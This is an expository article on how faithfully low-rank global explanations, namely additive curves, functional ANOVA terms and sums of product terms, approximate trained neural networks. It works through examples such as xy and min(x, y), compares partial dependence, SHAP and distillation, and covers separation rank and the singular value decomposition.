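# Faithfulness of low-rank global explanations of trained neural networks

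## What a low-rank global explanation is

A low-rank global explanation of a neural network is a short formula, written as a sum of a few terms, that approximates the network's output over a stated range of inputs. Each term is a curve in one input or, in richer versions, a product of such curves. The network may contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, too many for anyone to take in, and the hope is that a person can read the formula instead. "Low-rank" means that the sum has few product terms. "Global" means that the formula must approximate the output for every input in the range, whereas many explanations of neural networks cover one prediction at a time.

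### The network and its stand-in

A trained network can be treated here as a function that takes d numbers x1, …, xd (such as an applicant's income, debts and months since the last loan) and returns a number f(x1, …, xd), such as a credit score. The network computes this number in layers. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) describes the layers as a chain of functions, each applied to the output of the one before. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, often max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

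Anyone who has the weights can therefore write f down exactly, but doing so doesn't help much. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. Such a network is tiny by today's standards, yet with the 22 inputs in the paper's loan data, it has about 275,000 weights and constants.

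A surrogate is a simple model g that someone fits to the outputs of a trained network in order to explain it. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. The person choosing the surrogate picks a set of inputs, runs the network on them, and fits a model from some readable class to the pairs of input and network output. This procedure doesn't use the true labels from the original data or the network's weights. *GLEAMS* (2024) traces the idea to TREPAN, a method from the mid-1990s in which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik approximated a network's outputs with a decision tree.

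A global explanation is a surrogate, or any other simple function, offered as a summary of the network's outputs over a whole stated set of inputs. A local explanation covers one input and perhaps its neighbourhood. LIME, probably the best-known local method, fits a small model to the network's outputs near the case in question. That is often what a loan applicant needs, but it is not much use for checking whether the score ever rises when it ought to fall. Tan and colleagues wanted to check this in a network trained on credit data from FICO, the credit-scoring company. FICO had encouraged modellers to make their predictions move in only one direction for 16 of the inputs. The global explanation had the right direction for 15 of them and the wrong one for "Months Since Most Recent Trade Open". The team then tested the network itself by varying that input across its range for every applicant,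 and the prediction rose for 70% of them. The surrogate had therefore captured a real pattern in the network, at least on average, but its single curve represented many different applicants and did not fit the other 30%.

Instead of explaining a network, one can fit the same kind of readable formula directly to the data and use it to make the predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should do this whenever the stakes are high, because such a model is its own explanation. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, do it with sums of products. A surrogate can be wrong about both the world and the network it explains, but a formula fitted directly to the data can only be wrong about the world, because it is itself the model.

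### Two forms of sum

Here are the two forms, for a network with d inputs.

Additive: g(x1, …, xd) = c + h1(x1) + h2(x2) + … + hd(xd)

Product: g(x1, …, xd) = u1(x1)·v1(x2)·…·w1(xd) + … + uR(x1)·vR(x2)·…·wR(xd)

In the first form, c is a constant and each h is an additive term, meaning a function of one input variable. Statisticians call this form a generalized additive model. The second form has R product terms, also called separable terms. Each is a product of functions that each depend on one input or, in some versions, one group of inputs. Liu and Hiabu credit Gregory Beylkin and Martin Mohlenkamp with introducing this form in 2005 to approximate a known function of many variables. The rank of a function is the smallest R for which such a sum equals it exactly, and some functions have no finite rank.

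Every additive explanation can be written in the product form. The term h1(x1) is a product whose other factors all equal 1, so a sum of d one-variable functions is a sum of d products (the constant can go into any of them). A sum of products cannot be written in the additive form if it has an interaction, that is, a part that no sum of functions of fewer variables can reproduce.

A low-rank explanation uses few terms because a person can look at a curve in one variable. Tan and colleagues plot each h with the input on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the output on the vertical axis. The contributions add, so the d plots together are the entire explanation.

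Products take more care to interpret, because a rising curve for x2 raises the term only where the product of the other factors is positive, and lowers it where that product is negative. Liu and Hiabu deal with this by forcing every factor to be positive and writing each stage of their model as one product minus another. Positive factors also prevent a problem with partial dependence plots, a standard tool that holds one input fixed and averages the output over all the others. For a single product, that average is the input's factor times a constant, so the plot has the right shape unless the constant is zero. The constant is the average of the other factors' product. If it is zero, the plot is flat and doesn't show the factor, but this can't happen when every factor is positive.

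A product explanation can also have too many curves to read easily. With d inputs, an additive explanation has d curves, while a sum of R products has R times d. Liu and Hiabu's larger models allow ten stages, and so up to 20 products, which would come to 160 curves with eight inputs. Rudin cites the old rule of thumb that people can handle about seven things at once, and Liu and Hiabu note that the popular tree-based predictors are also sums, but of hundreds of weak terms, which nobody can read. The product form is therefore appealing only when R is small, and whether a small R is possible depends on the network, not on the analyst.

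### Scoring the match

Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated input distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs. The distribution might be the training data, fresh data, or all points in a box, weighted equally.

Variance explained is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the network's output:

variance explained = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f)

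The score equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the network's average output. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) uses this score under its usual name, R², and computes it on both the data used to fit the surrogate and test data, since a flexible surrogate can match the network closely on the inputs it was fitted to but poorly on new ones.

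Maximum error is the largest gap |f − g| over all the stated inputs. It depends on which inputs the distribution allows, but not on how often they occur. A surrogate that fails only on rare inputs can therefore explain nearly all the variance and still have a very large maximum error.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) breaks every faithfulness score into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to judge each one, and how to combine the judgements. Requiring an explanation to be "faithful" settles none of these. The paper is about local explanations, but the same breakdown applies to global ones. Variance explained averages squared gaps, maximum error takes the largest gap, and both require a choice of inputs.

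Neither score measures whether the network's predictions are correct. A surrogate copies the network, including its mistakes. It can also copy the network well and still predict the real outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network trained on medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.9186, but underperformed at predicting the actual costs. Tan and colleagues rightly report the two comparisons separately, as fidelity (to the network) and accuracy (on the original labels).

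### The smallest example: f = xy

Let x and y each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the network compute f = xy. The output is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ, so its average is 0 and its variance is 1.

An additive function explains none of the variance in f. Averaging f over y gives 0 whether x is +1 or −1, and averaging over x gives 0 for either value of y. No other additive function does better. For any g = c + a(x) + b(y), the average of f·g is zero because each term of the product contains a leftover factor of x or y that averages to zero. The mean squared error is therefore 1 plus the average of g², which reaches its minimum of 1 when g = 0.

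Every additive g also has a maximum error of at least 1. Adding the outputs at the two corners where the signs agree and subtracting those at the two corners where they differ gives 4 for f and 0 for every additive g. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 4, so the largest is at least 1.

One product term, x times y, gets everything. Variance explained is 1 and maximum error is 0.

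Something similar happens in trained networks. Tan and colleagues trained one network on a synthetic function of ten inputs and another on the same function with several interactions added, including x1·x2. The additive surrogate's curve for x2 was the same for both networks. Because x1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the x1·x2 term averages to zero, so a reader can't tell from the curve that x2 also affects the output through its interaction with x1.

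The example also shows that faithfulness depends heavily on the input distribution. If the corner where both inputs are −1 never occurs, xy equals x + y − 1 exactly on the three remaining corners, so the additive form, which was useless on all four, fits perfectly. At the missing corner, that formula gives −3, while the network gives +1.

### Two senses of "faithful"

Suppose a surrogate scores perfectly. Has it explained the network? People use the word "faithful" for two different achievements here.

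An explanation is faithful in prediction if it matches the network's outputs on the stated inputs to within the stated error. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the word in roughly this sense for language models' explanations of their own answers, which should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. An explanation is faithful to the mechanism if it also matches the way the network computes those outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these two properties behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Their test for explanatory faithfulness is whether the explanation's intermediate values closely match the network's, layer by layer, over a distribution of inputs.

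The xy example shows how the two differ. One network computes xy on the four corners by adding the inputs, taking the absolute value, and subtracting 1. (Two neurons compute the absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).) Another network subtracts one input from the other, takes the absolute value, and subtracts that from 1. Both agree with xy on all four corners, so the single product term is perfectly faithful in prediction to both, but neither network multiplies x by y. The networks can also disagree with each other away from the corners. At x = y = 0, the first gives −1 and the second gives +1, while the product is 0.

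In a higher-stakes example from Rudin, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, without using race as an input. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could mimic the model fairly well, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model predicts arrest because someone is black. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations, which seems about right for a formula fitted only to outputs. Fitting a formula to outputs can't by itself ensure that it is faithful to the network's mechanism, so someone has to check it against the network's internals.

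Rudin also makes a stronger claim, that explanations *must* be wrong, because one that matched the model completely would equal the model and make it redundant. This is less convincing for low-rank sums. A network can use 275,000 constants to compute a function that three product terms would reproduce exactly. f and g would then be the same function, but g would be much shorter and therefore useful. Whether any trained network is like this depends on its rank, which Rudin's argument doesn't address.

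Even an explanation that is faithful to a network's mechanism describes only the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a network can predict a phenomenon well without working the way the phenomenon works, so making an explanation of the network more accurate does not make it an explanation of nature.

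### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe surrogates as a trade-off among complexity, fidelity and coverage, where coverage is the size of the region in which the surrogate has to apply. If the region is smaller, a simpler model will fit it, or the same model will fit it better. In one demonstration, they fitted a linear classifier to a neural network's decisions inside circles of different sizes around one point. The fit improved as the circle shrank from its widest setting. The coefficient on the first input also changed sign, so that input had opposite effects in the wide and narrow surrogates.

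A global explanation can't reduce its error by covering a smaller region, so the remaining tradeoff is between the number of terms and the error. Herbinger and colleagues take an intermediate approach, splitting the input space with a decision tree and fitting an additive model in each piece. For the function xy, a single split on x is enough, since the function equals y where x = +1 and −y where x = −1. However, the reader now has to read a tree as well as the curves, and the tree grows when there are many interactions.

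The xy example favors the product form. A fairer test is min(x, y), the smaller of two inputs, with x and y independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden neuron can compute this function, because min(x, y) = y − max(0, y − x). The neuron computes max(0, y − x), and the output subtracts that from y. The function's graph has a crease along the diagonal x = y, where the smaller input switches from one to the other. Neither the sum nor the product of a curve in x and a curve in y can reproduce that crease exactly.

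## Explanations built from additive terms

A sum of curves can still come fairly close to min(x, y), and functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) gives the exact distance. This method, which goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, splits a function of independent inputs into a constant, one curve per input, and interactions among two or more inputs. The constant and the curves add up to the additive explanation with the lowest squared error, and the interactions add up to the difference between the function and that explanation.

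### Splitting a function into pieces

Suppose the d inputs of a network f are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. The decomposition starts from an overall average and works upwards:

f0 = average of f over all inputs

fj(xj) = average of f with xj held fixed − f0

fjk(xj, xk) = average of f with xj and xk held fixed − fj(xj) − fk(xk) − f0

Here fj is the main effect of input j, and fjk is the interaction between inputs j and k. Interactions among three inputs are computed in the same way, by holding the three fixed, averaging f over the other inputs, and subtracting the terms for all smaller subsets of those three. The term for all d inputs is what remains of f after subtracting every other term, so the terms add up to f exactly.

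Every piece except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. For a pair, averaging fjk over xk turns the average of f with both inputs fixed into the average with only xj fixed, which is fj + f0. The main effect fk averages to zero, which leaves fj + f0 − fj − f0 = 0. Larger pieces work the same way.

The pieces are therefore orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different pieces averages to zero. One of the two must have an input that the other lacks. If we average over that input first and hold the others fixed, the piece without it stays constant and the piece with it averages to zero, so their product averages to zero. This step requires independent inputs, because if the inputs were correlated, fixing the others would change the distribution of the remaining one.

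The variance of f is therefore the sum of the variances of its pieces, because squaring f − f0 gives the square of each piece plus cross-products that average to zero.

Now take any additive explanation g = c + h1(x1) + … + hd(xd), with each h shifted to average zero and the leftovers moved into c. The cross-products vanish here as well, so

mean squared error = (f0 − c)² + sum over j of the average of (fj − hj)² + variance of all the interactions

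Choosing c = f0 and hj = fj reduces the error to the interaction variance, which no choice of curves can change. The best additive explanation is therefore the constant plus the main effects, and the share of variance it explains is the main effects' variance divided by the total variance. In *midr*, a software package for fitting such explanations, Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) call the remaining share the uninterpreted variation ratio.

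### The additive part of min(x, y)

Hold x fixed and average min(x, y) over y, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Where y is below x, the minimum is y, which contributes x²/2 to the average. Elsewhere the minimum is x, which contributes x(1 − x). The total is x − x²/2. Its mean is 1/3, so the main effect of x is x − x²/2 − 1/3, and y has the same one. Adding the constant, which is also 1/3, gives the best additive explanation:

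g(x, y) = x + y − (x² + y²)/2 − 1/3

The variance of min(x, y) is 1/18. Each main effect has variance 1/45, so the two together account for 2/45, or 80 percent of the total. The interaction accounts for the remaining 1/90.

The explanation accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the network's output, but its errors are unevenly spread. At (0, 0) the network outputs 0 and the explanation gives −1/3, although the smaller of two nonnegative numbers can't be negative. At (1, 1) the network outputs 1 and the explanation gives 2/3. The maximum error, reached at both points, is 1/3 of the network's output range and about three times the root mean squared error of 0.105.

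A different additive explanation, (x + y)/2 − 1/4, has a smaller maximum error of 1/4. No additive function can do better, by the same four-corner argument used for xy. Adding the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and subtracting those at the other two corners gives 1 for the network and 0 for any additive function. The sizes of the four errors must therefore total at least 1, so at least one error must be 1/4 or more. However, this explanation accounts for only 62.5 percent of the variance. Which additive explanation is best therefore depends on whether the criterion is maximum error or variance explained.

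### Getting the curves out of a real network

Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, estimates the averages from data, because a trained network has no convenient formula to integrate. The method sets one input to a value z in every row of the data, runs the network on the altered rows, and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values of z traces a curve. When the inputs are independent, the curve minus its mean is the main effect, up to sampling error. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) warn in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that subtracting the mean matters if the curves are to be added together. Each raw curve averages to roughly the network's mean output, so adding d of them counts that mean d times.

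The alternative is to fit an additive surrogate to the network's outputs, which Tan and colleagues call model distillation. They fit all the curves jointly to minimize mean squared error. For a classifier, the target is the raw score before the network converts it into a probability. With independent inputs and enough data, distillation and partial dependence should produce the same curves, because the main effects minimize squared error. The curves can differ when inputs are correlated.

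The team built its curves from either splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces) or averaged collections of small decision trees. Its networks predicted bicycle rentals, loan risk scores, the type of particle in a telescope's recordings (the Magic data), pneumonia risk and credit risk. The data sets had 10 to 46 inputs and roughly 10,000 to 43,000 rows. The table gives the root mean squared gap between each explanation and the network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, so lower is better. "Averaged SHAP" and "averaged gradients" are local methods that the team turned into global curves by averaging the contributions for each value of an input.

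| Explanation | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Distilled, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Distillation has the lowest error in every column, as expected, because it is the only method that minimizes the error reported in the table. In the Loan column, partial dependence has more than twice the error of the distilled splines, although the two would coincide in the ideal case. Correlated inputs could explain this gap, as could the excessive smoothness that Tan and colleagues noticed in their partial dependence curves.

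The columns use different units, so a lower number for FICO than for Magic doesn't by itself mean a better explanation. Comparing the explanations with each network's own accuracy is more useful. On the credit data, the distilled curves ranked borrowers by risk about as well as the network did. On the bicycle data, the network's predictions had an error of 0.38, while the distilled curves had an error of 0.98. The curves also differed from the network's predictions by 0.92, more than twice the network's own error, so a large part of what made the network good at predicting rentals was not additive.

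A surrogate might also reproduce patterns in the data that the network never learned, and several of the experiments test for this. The team trained a good network and a poor one on data from the same known additive function. The distilled curves followed the true curves closely for the good network but matched only their general shape for the poor one, as expected if the curves describe the networks. In another experiment, they added 1 to the rental figure wherever humidity was between 55 and 65 and retrained the network. The new humidity curve had a bump of about that height. They also trained a pneumonia network on inputs that doctors had grouped into bands. The surrogate received only the ungrouped measurements, yet its curves had steps at the edges of the bands.

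These are decent tests of whether the curves track the network's outputs. But each planted change involved a single input, which makes the tests easier because an additive explanation can represent that kind of pattern.

### Additive networks and the meaning of a curve

Most later work on additive models with neural networks has gone into fitting them directly to data. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and trains all of them together, and a neural basis model saves time by building every curve from one shared set of learned functions. Either could serve as a surrogate by training on another network's outputs instead of the labels. Both can also include pairwise terms, and then a difficulty appears. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, illustrate it with two ways of writing one function:

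x1 + x2 + x1x2 = −x1 + x2 + x1(x2 + 2)

The two sides are equal for every input, so they get the same score on any fidelity measure. But the curve for x1 rises in the left-hand version and falls in the right-hand one, because the pairwise term on the right includes some of the main effect. Ordinary training can produce either version.

The remedy is the zero-average rule from the ANOVA derivation, which Park and colleagues call the sum-to-zero condition. If x1 and x2 both average zero, the left-hand version satisfies it and the right-hand one doesn't, since x1(x2 + 2) averages to 2x1 over x2. Their model, ANOVA-TPNN, builds the condition into its parts. Each part is a smooth step in one input, with a height of 1 on one side and a negative height on the other, chosen so that the step averages to zero over that input. A main effect is a weighted sum of steps. An interaction is a weighted sum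 of products of steps, which automatically averages to zero over each of its inputs. (The interactions in this additive model are therefore sums of product terms.)

The team tested whether this makes the curves more reliable by refitting each model on ten random training samples and measuring how much its terms changed. A score of zero means all ten fits agreed. On California housing prices, with main effects only, ANOVA-TPNN scored 0.012, compared with 0.045 for the neural additive model and 0.039 for the neural basis model. ANOVA-TPNN was the most stable of the three on eight of nine data sets, and on all nine when the models included pairwise terms.

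A test on synthetic data is more informative because the true terms are known. The team ranked the fitted terms by size and computed how often a term that belonged to the true function ranked above one that didn't. Random ranking would give 0.5. ANOVA-TPNN scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on three functions, and the neural basis model scored near 0.5. The neural additive model scored between 0.31 and 0.38, meaning that false terms usually ranked above true ones, so treating its largest terms as the important ones would have been misleading more often than not.

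ANOVA-TPNN lost little accuracy as a result. On California housing, its version with pairwise terms had an error of 0.512, against 0.518 for an ordinary deep network and 0.614 for the version without pairs. On the FICO credit data, adding pairs made almost no difference. These results suggest that many tabular problems need no terms beyond pairs, but they are only indirect evidence of how well such terms explain a particular network, because two models can predict house prices equally well overall and still disagree about individual houses.

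### What averaging loses

Even the correct main effect can leave out most of what an input does. Liu and Hiabu construct a case with three independent, normally distributed inputs, where the outcome (apart from some noise) is

f = x1² · x2 · (1 + x3)

Here x1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, x2 has mean −1 and standard deviation 1.5, and x3 has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.8. The input x1 affects the output, since moving it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 4·x2·(1 + x3). But the partial dependence on x1 is an average over x2 and x3, and 1 + x3 averages to zero, so the curve is x1² · (−1) · 0, a flat line. Liu and Hiabu fitted several kinds of model to large samples from this function, and all of them had a nearly flat partial dependence on x1.

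In the ANOVA decomposition of f, which has variance 6.24, only x3 has a nonzero main effect, which accounts for 10 percent of the variance. The interaction of x1 with x3 accounts for 21 percent, that of x2 with x3 for 23 percent, and the three-way interaction for the remaining 46 percent. The best additive explanation therefore has one sloping line and two flat ones and misses 90 percent of the variance, even though a single product term reproduces f exactly.

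Total masking in this example is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. If the mean of x3 were −0.5 instead of −1, the partial dependence on x1 would be −0.5·x1², and the parabola would be visible again. But partial masking will happen wherever an input raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. A fidelity score of 10 percent is a clear warning, but people who only look at partial dependence plots often don't compute it. An analyst can also draw a separate curve for each row of data, holding that row's other inputs fixed. Here that would give a fan of parabolas, some opening upwards and some downwards, whose average is flat.

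SHAP, probably the most widely used explanation method for tabular data, loses information in a different way. This local method divides a single prediction among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. An input's share is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. When the inputs are independent, each one gets its whole ANOVA main effect, half of every pairwise interaction it belongs to, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. Park and colleagues use this form to compute Shapley values quickly.

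An input's main effect and its share of an interaction can cancel in its Shapley value. Let x and y each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, and let f = x + 2xy. The main effect of x is x, y has no main effect, and the interaction is 2xy. At x = 1, y = −1, the output is −1. The Shapley value of x is its main effect, 1, plus half the interaction, −1, so it is zero. Yet changing x to −1 would change the output from −1 to +1. Liu and Hiabu conclude more generally that a Shapley value of zero doesn't make an input irrelevant or inactive at that point.

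Turning SHAP into a global explanation also brings back the masking problem. Averaging an input's Shapley values over the other inputs, while holding that input fixed, reduces every interaction to zero and leaves only the main effect. With independent inputs, the averaged SHAP curve is the partial dependence curve, so for x1 in the masked example it would be just as flat. The average *size* of the Shapley values, which many people plot as a measure of importance, would not be zero for x1, but it doesn't show the direction or shape of the effect. On the bicycle data, Tan and colleagues found that adding up the individual SHAP values for each case predicted rentals with an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's. After they averaged the values into one curve per input, the error was 1.02.

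### Adding pairwise terms

The obvious fix is to keep the additive form and add terms for pairs of inputs. In the ANOVA decomposition, this moves the pairwise interactions from the error into the explanation, so the remaining error is the variance of the interactions among three or more inputs. When Tan and colleagues did this on the bicycle data, the error in predicting rentals fell from 0.98 to 0.60, which is most of the way to the network's 0.38. One of the new terms combines the time of day with whether it is a working day. It can show that rentals peak between 7 and 9 in the morning and between 5 and 7 in the evening on working days, but in the middle of the day at weekends, which no single curve for the time of day can represent. A reader would immediately recognize the working-day peaks as commuting.

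The package from Asashiba and colleagues uses least squares to fit main effects, and optionally pairwise terms, to any model's outputs. It constrains each term to average zero and reports the share of variance that the terms don't explain.

Pairwise terms cannot capture interactions among three or more inputs. In the masked example, adding them raises the explained share from 10 to 54 percent, and the remaining 46 percent comes from a three-way interaction. For a product of three independent inputs that are each +1 or −1, pairwise terms explain nothing. The bicycle network also had a three-way interaction, among time of day, working day and temperature.

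The number of terms also grows quickly. With d inputs there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the 22 inputs of the loan data give 231 surfaces to inspect. Including triples adds 1,540 terms, none of which can be drawn as a single surface on a flat page. Park and colleagues also worked with data sets of 136 to 699 inputs, and 699 inputs have 243,951 pairs. Fitting every pair would have needed very large computing resources, so they first screened for likely interactions using a trained network's weights, and fitted only those. On one of the data sets, a Microsoft search-ranking problem, a neural basis model with screened pairs had an error of 0.755, compared with the 0.750 that earlier researchers reported with every pair included. Screening therefore seems to lose little accuracy, at least on that problem, but this depends on finding the right pairs.

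Terms with more inputs are also harder to build. The accuracy guarantee for ANOVA-TPNN covers any function that doesn't change too abruptly. Its error bound shrinks roughly as one over K for a curve made of K steps, one over the square root of K for a pair made of K products of steps, and one over the cube root of K for a triple. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes about 10 times as many parts for a curve, 100 times as many for a pair and 1,000 times as many for a triple. The bound has to hold for the worst functions in a large class, so a particular network could need far fewer parts.

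People seem to cope well with additive explanations. Tan and colleagues gave machine learning practitioners several kinds of global explanation, and the practitioners used additive ones better than decision trees, which overwhelmed them when large. Explanations that modelled interactions tended to be more accurate, however. The practitioners' results are a good reason to start with additive curves, but these don't help when the network's behaviour depends mostly on interactions.

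How much accuracy the additive form loses depends on the function. Liu and Hiabu compared the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model with pairwise terms, to models made of products, fitting all of them directly to data. They found that the additive model was the better choice for largely additive problems. But on a data set about social mobility, where the inputs are known to combine roughly by multiplication, the additive model's error was 20.21, compared with 7.73 for a sum of at most two product terms.

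For a network with two inputs, adding the pairwise term doesn't simplify anything. With min(x, y), that term is 1/3 − max(x, y) + (x² + y²)/2, which still has the crease along the diagonal. Adding it to the two curves gives a perfect score only because the sum is the original function. All of the difficulty is now in the pairwise term, which depends on both inputs.

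## Product terms for two groups of inputs

A sum of product terms can include interactions. When the inputs form just two groups, linear algebra gives the smallest number of terms that reproduces a function exactly and the smallest mean squared error that a given number of terms can reach.

### Reading a function as a table

Let x stand for one group of inputs and y for the other. In a credit model, x might hold everything about the applicant and y everything about the loan. The network's outputs f(x, y) form a table with a row for every possible x and a column for every possible y. A language model's scores for possible continuations form a similar table, with a row for each text so far and a column for each continuation. The full table is usually infinite, but we can sample a finite part by choosing some values of each variable and running the network on every combination.

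The rank of a finite table is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The two-group rank of f, which some papers call separation rank, is the largest rank of any finite table sampled from f. If these ranks have no upper bound, the two-group rank is infinite.

In the table of a single product u(x)·v(y), every row is a multiple of the same row, so the rank is at most 1. In the table of a sum of R products, every row is a weighted sum of R fixed rows, so the rank is at most R. The converse also holds, which means that the two-group rank is exactly the fewest product terms that add up to f. Neuman (1982), in *Functions of the form ∑ fi(x)gi(t) in L2*, states this for any function, even a discontinuous one, and gives a recipe for the terms. Suppose the rank is N. Choose values p1, …, pN of x and q1, …, qN of y whose N-by-N table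 K has rank N. Adding a row for any other x and a column for any other y gives a table whose determinant must be zero, and solving that equation for f(x, y) gives

f(x, y) = [f(x, q1), …, f(x, qN)] · K⁻¹ · [f(p1, y), …, f(pN, y)]ᵀ

The right-hand side is a sum of N products, so N rows and N columns determine the rest of the table.

For cos(x + y), if the chosen values of both x and y are 0 and π/2, K has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two columns are cos x and −sin x, and the two rows are cos y and −sin y. The formula gives cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, which is the angle addition identity for cosine, and the rank is 2.

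An additive function a(x) + b(y) is a sum of two products, so its rank is at most 2. Larger groups can need more terms. *On the Stochastic Rank of Metric Functions* (Balov, 2018) shows that the squared distance between two points with n coordinates each has rank n + 2. Expanding the squares gives one term that depends only on x, one that depends only on y, and n terms of the form −2xᵢyᵢ.

The rank of min(x, y) is infinite. Using 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for both inputs and multiplying the outputs by 3 gives the table

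| | y = 1/3 | y = 2/3 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 2/3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Subtracting each row from the one below it leaves the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which are independent, so this table has rank 3. The same subtraction shows that the table for any n equally spaced values has rank n. A network with a single hidden neuron can therefore need infinitely many product terms. Conversely, cos(x + y) needs only two product terms, but no finite network of max(0, z) neurons computes it exactly, because the graph of such a network consists of flat pieces.

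### Tests for finite rank

The rank of a sampled table is a lower bound on the rank of f, because a larger table could have a higher rank. An upper bound has to come from a formula for f.

If f has a Taylor series in y, the coefficient of each power of y is a function of x. Balov proves that f has rank k exactly when k is the smallest number of functions whose weighted sums give all of these coefficients. For cos(x + y), the coefficients are cos x, −sin x, −(cos x)/2, (sin x)/6 and so on. Each is a multiple of cos x or sin x, so the rank is 2. For the exponential of xy, the coefficients are 1, x, x²/2, x³/6 and so on. Weighted sums of a finite set of functions can't give all of these powers, so the rank is infinite even though the function is smooth.

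An older test uses derivatives. Čadek and Šimša (1991), in *Decomposition of smooth functions of two multidimensional variables*, trace it to an announcement by Cyparissos Stephanos at a mathematical congress in 1904. For single inputs x and y, let Dm be the determinant of the m-by-m table whose entries are the derivatives of f, taken 0 to m − 1 times in x down the rows and 0 to m − 1 times in y across the columns. The first two are

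D1 = f

D2 = f · ∂²f/∂x∂y − (∂f/∂x) · (∂f/∂y)

If f is a sum of m products, then Dm+1 is zero everywhere, so one point where it isn't zero rules out m terms. To conclude that m terms are enough, we need Dm+1 to be zero everywhere, Dm to be zero nowhere, and the domain to contain every combination of the allowed x and y values. *Lower-dimensional decompositions using complex variables* (Tutschke, 1998) opens with the claim that a sum of n products exists if and only if the larger determinant vanishes, and adds the condition on the smaller determinant only in a lemma.

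The condition on Dm matters, as a counterexample built from x² and x|x| shows. Bostan and Dumas (2013), in *Wronskians and Linear Independence*, recall Giuseppe Peano's observation that these two functions are independent but the corresponding one-variable test does not detect it. With two inputs, they give f = x²y² + x|x|·y|y|. This equals 2x²y² where x and y have the same sign and 0 elsewhere, so D2 is zero everywhere. But the table of f for x and y equal to ±1 has 2s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank is 2.

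An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. According to a review of Gauchman and Rubel's *Sums of products of functions of x times functions of y* (1989), if such a function is a sum of n sufficiently smooth products on part of a connected region, it is a sum of n products on all of it. Networks built from max(0, z) are not analytic, and the derivative test can badly underestimate their rank. For example, min(x, y) depends on only one input away from the diagonal, so D2 is zero there, while D1 is positive whenever both inputs are. The function does have rank one on each side of the diagonal, but neither side contains every combination of x and y values, and the rank on the whole square is infinite. For these networks, sampled tables are a safer guide than derivatives.

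### The best fit with R terms

An infinite rank may not matter if all but a few of the terms are tiny. The singular value decomposition shows how large they are. It applies when the two groups are independent of each other and the average of f² is finite. (Inputs inside a group may be correlated, which is more freedom than the ANOVA decomposition allows.) The decomposition is

f(x, y) = σ1·u1(x)·v1(y) + σ2·u2(x)·v2(y) + …

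The numbers σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. Each u and each v has a mean square of 1. Different u's are orthogonal, and so are different v's. The cross-products therefore average to zero, as in the ANOVA decomposition, and the average of f² is σ1² + σ2² + …. Stopping after R terms leaves a mean squared error of σ²R+1 + σ²R+2 + ….

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no sum of R products has a smaller mean squared error than the R terms of the decomposition with the largest singular values. For each fixed y, any sum of R products is a weighted sum of the same R functions of x. These can be replaced with orthogonal functions p1, …, pR that have the same weighted sums and mean squares of 1. With the best weights, the sum accounts for w1σ1² + w2σ2² + … of the average of f², where wk is the share of uk's mean square that the p's can reproduce. No wk can exceed 1, and the w's can't total more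 than R, because each p has a mean square of 1 to spread among the u's. The amount accounted for is therefore largest when wk is 1 for each of the R largest singular values, which the decomposition achieves. The argument needs exactly two groups, and with three or more, a best sum of R products may not exist.

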